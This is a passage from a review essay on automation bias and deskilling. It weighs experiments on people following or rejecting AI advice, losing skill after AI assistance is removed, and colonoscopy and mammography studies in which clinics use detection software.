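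In the third experiment, some people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, along with immediate feedback. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who received neither. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce uncritical reliance but don't eliminate it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. The distinction matters in a clinic, where a doctor may not learn for months, if ever, that she accepted a wrong answer.

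With money and feedback, people made fewer mistakes overall, but wrong advice from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy at least as much, compared with working unaided. Unaided accuracy rose from 42% to 64%, while accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 31% to 46%. Wrong advice therefore left people 12 points below the unaided level without the incentives and 19 points below it with them.

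### When using the AI pays

A person who sometimes follows wrong advice may still be better off with it. Let *p* be the share of the time that the AI is right. With the rounded effects from the first puzzle experiment, using it pays on average if

25p > 15(1 − p)

which means that *p* must exceed 15/40, or 37.5%.

| AI is right | Points gained from right advice | Points lost to wrong advice | Net effect |
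|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 6.25 | 11.25 | −5 |
| 37.5% | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 7.5 | +5 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 1.5 | +21 |
| 99% | 24.75 | 0.15 | +24.6 |

The chatbot in the experiment was right half the time, so people gained from it on average. But when they asked it for an answer and it gave a wrong one, they usually followed it.

How often an aid must be right to improve overall performance depends on the task. In the flight simulator, the monitor raised correct responses from about 82% to 94% on the 88 events it handled properly, but lowered them from nearly 100% to 47% on the 12 where it failed. A monitor with those effects has to be right about 80% of the time to break even. The one in the experiment was right 88% of the time, and the students who had it scored 5 points higher overall than those who didn't.

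The break-even point also depends on the person. In the third puzzle experiment, it was about 31% for people given neither money nor feedback, and about 53% for people given both. These figures are rough because each participant answered only one puzzle unaided. The second group could solve more puzzles alone, so they had less to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice. By the same logic, a doctor whose unaided skill has declined should accept help from a less accurate system than she would have before.

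The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If each mistake the AI caused did five times as much harm as each one it prevented, the break-even point would rise from 37.5% to 75%. A hospital would therefore want to know what kinds of mistakes its software causes, as well as how many.

Past the break-even point, people do better with the AI than without it, but they may still not be using it well, because they could gain more by rejecting its wrong advice. With a chatbot that is right half the time, someone who benefited fully from the right advice and lost nothing to the wrong advice would gain 12.5 points instead of 5. Automation bias could therefore be lowering scores in this experiment by at most 7.5 points at that accuracy, and by at most 1.5 points at 90% accuracy.

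Even some of that loss isn't bias, since no reasonable amount of checking would catch every error. A fair test for bias is whether someone ignored evidence that she could easily have checked and had reason to trust. The flight simulator experiment comes close to meeting this standard, because the gauges were on the same screen and the students knew they were accurate, but the joystick task competed for their attention.

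The puzzle results are harder to interpret. Participants probably knew from experience that chatbots usually answer such questions correctly, and they could not have known that the researchers had made this one give some wrong answers. Copying every answer would also have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 46% that participants averaged alone. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. But the experiments suggest that many people accepted wrong answers to puzzles they could easily have solved, and those people were not following that policy well.

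### People who reject good advice

Relying too little on AI can be as harmful as relying on it too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those with access to the AI model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians would have done much better on these cases by copying its answers. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little. Physicians may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

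Psychologists call the tendency to reject useful automated advice *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two results are compatible if people start with high expectations of machines and lose confidence sharply when they see mistakes, which might help explain why unnoticed errors are so dangerous.

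Civil servants do not seem especially prone to defer to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, citizens followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, which the paper calls "selective adherence". The third, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, aided by an algorithm, had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more careful.

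Selective adherence would undermine human oversight even if people followed algorithms no more than they follow experts. An official who accepts an algorithm's unfair accusations against one group but questions them against another corrects its errors unevenly, though her average rate of following advice could look reasonable.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Holding people responsible.* In the study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

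Some experiments ask people to decide before they see the AI's advice. If a radiologist records her own view first, any disagreement with the software is obvious and gives her a reason to look again. *Thinking Twice* (2026) cites research in which this sequence made people more accurate than those working alone, probably because it encouraged independent thought. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it alongside two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

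The method's main drawback is that it saves no reading time, since the radiologist reads every scan before seeing the software's marks. Saving time may be why the clinic bought the software. But reading every scan first also preserves unaided practice, which the other remedies mostly don't.

*Explanations.* People might catch more errors if the AI explained its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases, using GPT-4's actual answers, including its mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

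But the improvement may have come from radiologists accepting more of GPT-4's correct answers. The step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch its errors. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases, and those who saw little or no explanation in 30.6%. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, which might be expected to encourage doubt, adopted the wrong first item in 80% of such cases. The three formats did not always fail on the same patients, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they give little support to the paper's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors correct the AI's mistakes.

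*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warning signals meant to reduce automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how likely the recommendation was to be right. The traffic light was based on ratings from three AI models from other families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

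This is one of the more promising results, because the signals took up almost none of the physicians' time. However, the result may overstate how well the signals would work in practice. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. With natural errors, the models might all make the same mistake, and the physicians would see a green light.

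A person who finds it as hard to check an answer as to work it out has little reason to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as checking becomes more difficult. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check reduced overreliance on hard mazes, but explanations made little difference on easy mazes, since people could just solve those themselves.

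This may be why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but a paragraph of medical reasoning may take as much expertise to evaluate as the original case. Sánchez suggests that this difference could also explain why AI has improved detection in large screening trials while GPT-4 barely helped physicians with complex diagnoses, but nobody has tested that explanation directly. Easier checking also does nothing to prevent errors of omission, because the AI hasn't marked anything to check.

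### Dependence without bias

Even if every remedy worked perfectly, people could still come to depend on AI, because they have good reasons to rely on accurate systems. A radiologist might take three minutes to check each of the software's results and always spot any error. If the software is right 90% of the time, she would find one error for every half hour of checking. If it is right 99.9% of the time, she would find one for every 50 hours. At some level of accuracy, her patients would benefit more if she spent those hours on something else.

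Engineers have long accepted this reasoning for some kinds of work. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that full automation is often the best solution for rigid tasks where failure is unlikely. A radiologist who stops checking such a system has weighed the evidence correctly, so she is not showing automation bias. But she has stopped practising, so her skill may decline, which would give her still more reason to rely on the software, as in the models of delegation.

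The least biased users could therefore end up the most dependent. The physicians who gained so little from GPT-4 used it badly, but their scores would have barely dropped without it. If they had learned to accept its advice exactly when it was better than their own judgment, their scores would have risen more, and losing access would have set them back further.

Some remedies for bias may even speed this up. If a green traffic light is almost always right, a doctor has good reason to skip every case that gets one, and she then gets no practice on them.

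## Experiments in which the AI is taken away

The most direct way to test whether people depend on an AI system is to take it away, whereas experiments with planted errors measure how people use it while they have it.

People who perform equally well with AI can have very different levels of skill without it. Suppose two groups of trainee radiologists each find 60% of tumours. After a month of practice, the group using software finds 90% with its help, while the group practising unaided finds 70%. The first group then loses the software. If they now find 70%, they learned as much as the others. If they find 60%, they learned nothing, and if they find 50%, they lost skill. Their score falls steeply in all three cases, so the fall alone doesn't show which of these happened. Researchers need a comparison with people who practised unaided, and a test beforehand to distinguish lost skill from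 missed learning.

### Losing a chatbot after ten minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group could use a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, for the first 12. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice material for an American college entrance exam.

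| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could solve those problems by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. If the excluded people were counted as failing all the final problems, both groups would average about 55%.

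Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by using three easy problems to select participants before anyone had AI. This excluded 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples that later disappeared, in case losing something from the screen was itself distracting. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the 6-point gap is the better estimate for fractions. The rise in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

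Skipped problems counted as wrong, and extra skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap in each experiment. Everyone received the same pay whether or not they skipped, so some people may still have been able to solve the problems but been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes ordinary effort feel slow. Giving up sooner could harm a student, but a radiologist in an outage has much stronger reasons to persist.

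*Answers and hints.* In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may come from differences between the people rather than from how they used it. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it at all, solved 89%, far more than those who never had AI. They can't have learned fractions from a chatbot they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the easy problems at the beginning showed no significant difference between the groups.

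The people who asked for answers also scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the first three, but the final problems were harder. The comparison group's score rose by a point, probably because they had practised on 11 problems in between, one of which was identical to a final problem. It looks more like the people who asked for answers missed out on learning from the practice problems than that they lost skill.

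### Practice scores and exam scores

The best-known evidence from schools comes from a field experiment with GPT-4, a much older model that OpenAI released in 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school maths students, who were in Turkey according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reported that the sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

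One group practised with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used "GPT Tutor", which gave hints and drew on material from teachers. A third had only traditional resources such as textbooks. In practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the third group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI, and the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the third group in relative terms, so a typical score of 60 would become about 50. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. Park and colleagues estimated a rate of forgetting from the GPT Base group's exam result.

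Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that students who used GPT Tutor did not score significantly higher in the exam than students without AI, although their practice scores had more than doubled. PsyPost also reported a mismatch between how much the students thought they had learned and how they performed.

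PsyPost also reported that students copied GPT-4's wrong answers onto their worksheets. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so this part of the harm may be smaller now. But copying a right answer gives no practice either. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot had the correct solutions, and the people who asked it for answers still did worst.

### Programmers learning a new tool

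Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who already had a profession. They asked 52 programmers, most with at least four years of experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (Shen and Tamkin also put the gap at 17%, though the difference they report, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15%.)

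The programmers with AI learned less and were not significantly faster on average. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. The gap in learning was largest on debugging, the skill of finding errors in code, which people need to check what an AI has written. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while those with AI typically ran into one.

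Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
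| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The seven participants who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI and took about as long. This fits the pattern in the fraction experiments, but the groups are tiny (the 86% comes from two people), and participants again chose how to use the AI.

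In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment platform, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then switched platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use AI on the final problems. Any undetected cheating could have made the gap look smaller or larger, depending on who cheated.

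People can depend on AI without losing any skill, as the hospital that grew around its scan reader did. Shen and Tamkin mention research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science tasks with AI but not after it was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". A firm that had promised clients such work would struggle to deliver it if the AI stopped working.

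### Essays and brain recordings

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. The 54 participants, mostly students from five Boston-area universities, had 20 minutes per essay, according to The Decoder. For three sessions, one group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

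In the first three sessions, ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They felt less ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. When they wrote without ChatGPT in the fourth session, some of their connectivity was still weaker. The paper calls this "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. They also found a contradiction in the original paper. Former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essay more accurately than the other group according to the results section, but less accurately according to the discussion. The fourth session reused familiar essay topics, and no group repeated a topic with the same tool, so the effect of switching tools could be confused with the effect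 of practice. Search engine users quoted their essays about as well as people without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delegation builds up cognitive debt.

Kosmyna and colleagues call *Your Brain on ChatGPT* preliminary on its project page. Even if the measurements are right, the study adds little to the evidence on dependence. Weaker connectivity may just mean that someone paid less attention, and it is not surprising that people can't quote sentences a chatbot wrote for them. A better test would compare the quality of essays that larger groups write after months with or without AI.

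### Support agents during outages

Outages at a company's AI supplier produced the most important contrary result. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm as the firm introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and new agents with it reached a rate in two months that took others eight to ten. But the agents could simply have been following suggestions, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at periods when the assistant had failed for a few minutes to a few hours.

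During these outages, agents handled chats faster than they had before they got the assistant. The improvement was small after one month of using it and clear after three, as one would expect if they were learning. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster in an outage than before they got the assistant. *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), interprets the outages as evidence that the assistant did not deskill the workforce.

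That reading is reasonable, but the data behind it are limited. The outage figures cover only the length of chats, not whether agents solved the customer's problem as often. Outages were also rare and may not have happened at random. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before the assistant was introduced, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. Agents are unlikely to be faster without help than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different. How the improvement grew over time is more informative than its size.

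### Why some people learned and others didn't

Copying seems to have helped the support agents and hurt the maths students. Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains the difference. An agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and soon faces a similar problem, whereas a student who copies a solution may skip the exercise. As he says, nobody has tested this by varying these conditions in one experiment.

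The agents also got a lot of practice without the assistant's help. They adopted only 38% of its suggestions on average, and in 30% to 40% of chats it made no suggestion even when it was working. Their job in effect included the regular practice without AI that the models of delegation recommend. They were also learning a different skill. The assistant was trained on the chats of the best agents, so it could show a novice how an expert would phrase a question to a customer. Good examples probably teach tactful phrasing better than they teach dividing fractions.

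*Novices and experts.* Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who were still learning. The programmers were professionals but new to Trio, and the gap in quiz scores appeared at every level of general experience. The newest support agents gained the most from the assistant, while those with more than a year in the job got almost no faster. An expert's skill would take far longer than an hour to fade, so the evidence on experts comes mainly from clinicians and pilots at work.

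### Minutes and months

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the chatbot, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) includes one of the few delayed tests. Students wrote code with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of it. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI and 48% of those with it recalled a line accurately. After 48 hours, the figures were 65% and 45%. The gap had narrowed, but the share of AI users who could recall nothing had risen from 24% to 41%, while it stayed at 4% for the others. The study had only 55 students, so these changes involve a handful of people, and the recall test measured memory of the code rather than the ability to program.

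Researchers studying longer periods have mostly had to give up random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a commercial learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared maths problems that AI could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on the problems AI could solve and learned less from them. *PAUSE* (2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports lasting harm to students' performance on later questions answered under supervision. The records don't show which students used AI, but a general decline in effort would not by itself explain why the change was concentrated in the problems AI could solve.

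Not every study finds a loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they were using it but left them neither better nor worse afterwards. It also argues that the results from maths, reading and programming don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

Even a lasting loss would not by itself amount to dependence. Someone who does six points worse on fractions after losing a chatbot can look up the method or ask a friend, and might catch up after ten more problems. Researchers could easily add a final stage in which everyone keeps practising unaided, and count how many problems it takes for the gap to close. If it closes in an afternoon, the loss matters little outside an exam.

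A brief drop in performance on a paid online task is even weaker evidence that a whole society depends on AI, since many other people may still have the skill. It does support the narrower claim that people who get answers from AI while learning may end up less skilled than their work suggests. An employer who judges trainees by what they produce with AI could therefore overestimate how many could take over in an outage.

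### Tutors that hold back the answer

If copying answers causes the harm, AI that guides people towards an answer might prevent it. GPT Tutor is the best evidence for this, but it combined hints with material from teachers, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Other research suggests that guidance can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study with 274 participants, people who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) cites a study in which physics undergraduates with a purpose-built AI tutor scored higher on an immediate test than students in an active-learning class.

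It is less clear how elaborate the guidance needs to be. Users of the guided learning system described in *AI Cosmos* (2026) learned about half a standard deviation more than people with a plain assistant. Their advantage over people using a chatbot acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. Simple instructions to teach may therefore provide much of the benefit.

The harder problem is getting people to use such tools. The chatbot in the fraction experiments would have given hints to anyone who asked, but most people asked for answers. A student with a guided tutor can usually open an ordinary chatbot as well. Schools can partly deal with this by holding exams without AI, which give students a reason to learn. Employers rarely set exams, and they often buy AI to save time, while guidance takes time. Shen and Tamkin note that ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming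 tool, already offer learning modes, but a junior programmer with a deadline that afternoon has little reason to switch one on.

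## Studies of professionals who use AI at work

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, has become the main test case for whether experienced professionals lose skill when they use AI. Clinics can switch the AI on and off, and many already count what their doctors find.

Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over several years. An endoscopist's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, each additional percentage point in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor looks.

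### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

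Before they had the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. If Zhang and colleagues' figure applies here, the later patients had about a 20% higher risk of cancer after the examination. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most closely linked to cancer, did not change.

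A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The study could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Similar centres without AI during the same months would have been a much better comparison.

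The fall was also very uneven:

| Centre | Detection before AI | Detection after AI, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Five female endoscopists also account for much of the drop. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while their 14 male colleagues' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

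Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors did 648 of the later examinations without AI, only 18% fewer than the 795 they had done before. It would be surprising if people with an average of 27 years' experience forgot how to spot adenomas in three months with that much practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Such a change in habits would harm patients just as much as lost ability, but it might be quicker to reverse. This explanation also makes the study a poor source for a rate of forgetting, which is how Park and colleagues used it in their model.

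In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice without AI, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. But the Polish centres already had days without AI, and detection on those days still fell. Separate records seem more useful, since a clinic that only tracked its overall detection rate might not notice this decline. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

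### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

The best later study did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

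| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group performed significantly better or worse after losing it than before first using it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase. Almost none of the improvement remains after adjusting for differences between doctors.

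So the trial neither supports nor refutes the Polish finding. For experienced doctors, its margin of error still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. A loss that lasted for only the first twenty examinations would be hard to see in an average over a hundred or more.

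Two other features of the trial could have hidden a loss. It excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which AI most often helps doctors find and which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The inexperienced doctors' last phase also came on average 17 months after their first. One might expect them to improve in that time, so an unchanged score could mean that they learned less than they would have without AI. Pedersen and colleagues had no group of trainees who never used AI to compare them with.

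The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegians may have paid the AI little attention, in which case they lost little when it was removed. Similarly, outages did not affect the customer support agents who ignored their assistant's suggestions.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

A study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors kept using AI. One hospital installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The study covered three years and 4,712 matched patients, and adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start continued to improve.

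This is reassuring about lasting harm, but over three years doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could offset a loss. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma, so the gap in cancer rates might also come from a difference between the patients that the matching missed.

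### What patients gain from the software

Any loss of unaided skill has to be weighed against the benefit of using AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, which is at the high end of reported gains. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which the rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. At Zhou's hospital, doctors using AI found adenomas in 40.1% of patients, compared with 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep the software.

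Most of the additional adenomas are small. In two trials discussed by Puig and Pellisé (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, AI did not increase the detection of advanced growths in people whose stool tests had found signs of blood, a group at higher risk of cancer. In the pooled trials, advanced growths were found in slightly more patients with AI (12.7%) than without it (11.5%). Removing more small growths also means more follow-up colonoscopies. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

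The detection rate may also be a weaker sign of careful work when doctors use AI. It became a measure of quality partly because a doctor who finds many adenomas is probably looking carefully everywhere. Software that marks tiny growths can raise the rate without making the doctor more careful. Losing a percentage point through carelessness might therefore harm patients more than gaining one from the software helps them.

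### When the gain outweighs the loss

Suppose for the moment that all points are equal. AI raises detection by 14.4 points when it is on, as in the trial Sánchez describes, and using it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. If AI is on in a share *p* of examinations, patients gain on average when

14.4p > 6(1 − p)

which means that *p* must exceed 6/20.4, or about 29%. A clinic that had AI for half of its examinations would come out 4.2 points ahead.

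This calculation assumes that the doctors in the trial's comparison group had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that such doctors had already become worse at working unaided because they used AI with other patients. If those doctors had lost 6 points, AI improved on their original performance by only 8.4 points, and the break-even point rises to 42%. Zhou objects that nobody can tell how common this is without checking the design of each trial, but it makes a large difference to the result:

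| Gain from AI in trials | Break-even if comparison doctors had lost nothing | Break-even if they had already lost 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 points (one trial) | 29% | 42% |
| 8.0 points (44 trials pooled) | 43% | 75% |

At the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. On those numbers, patients would not have gained even if the doctors had always used AI. However, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance. The later patients could also have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case the 6-point drop overstates how much the doctors' unaided detection declined.

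The 29% break-even is only an illustration, because it combines a gain and a loss from different doctors and patients. The starting detection rate was 40.4% in the trial and 28.4% in the Polish centres. If AI raises detection in proportion to the starting rate, it would add about 10 points in Poland, and the break-even would be 37%. In the original calculation, the break-even ranges from 10% to 42% across the confidence interval for the loss.

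A hospital that buys the software will probably leave it on nearly all the time. If AI is on in 95% of examinations, the original figures give an average gain of 13.4 points, so the hospital should clearly use it. During an outage, however, the hospital would still do 6 points worse than it did before buying the software.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas. The first and last rows below come from Sánchez's description of an earlier analysis of the same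 trial.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

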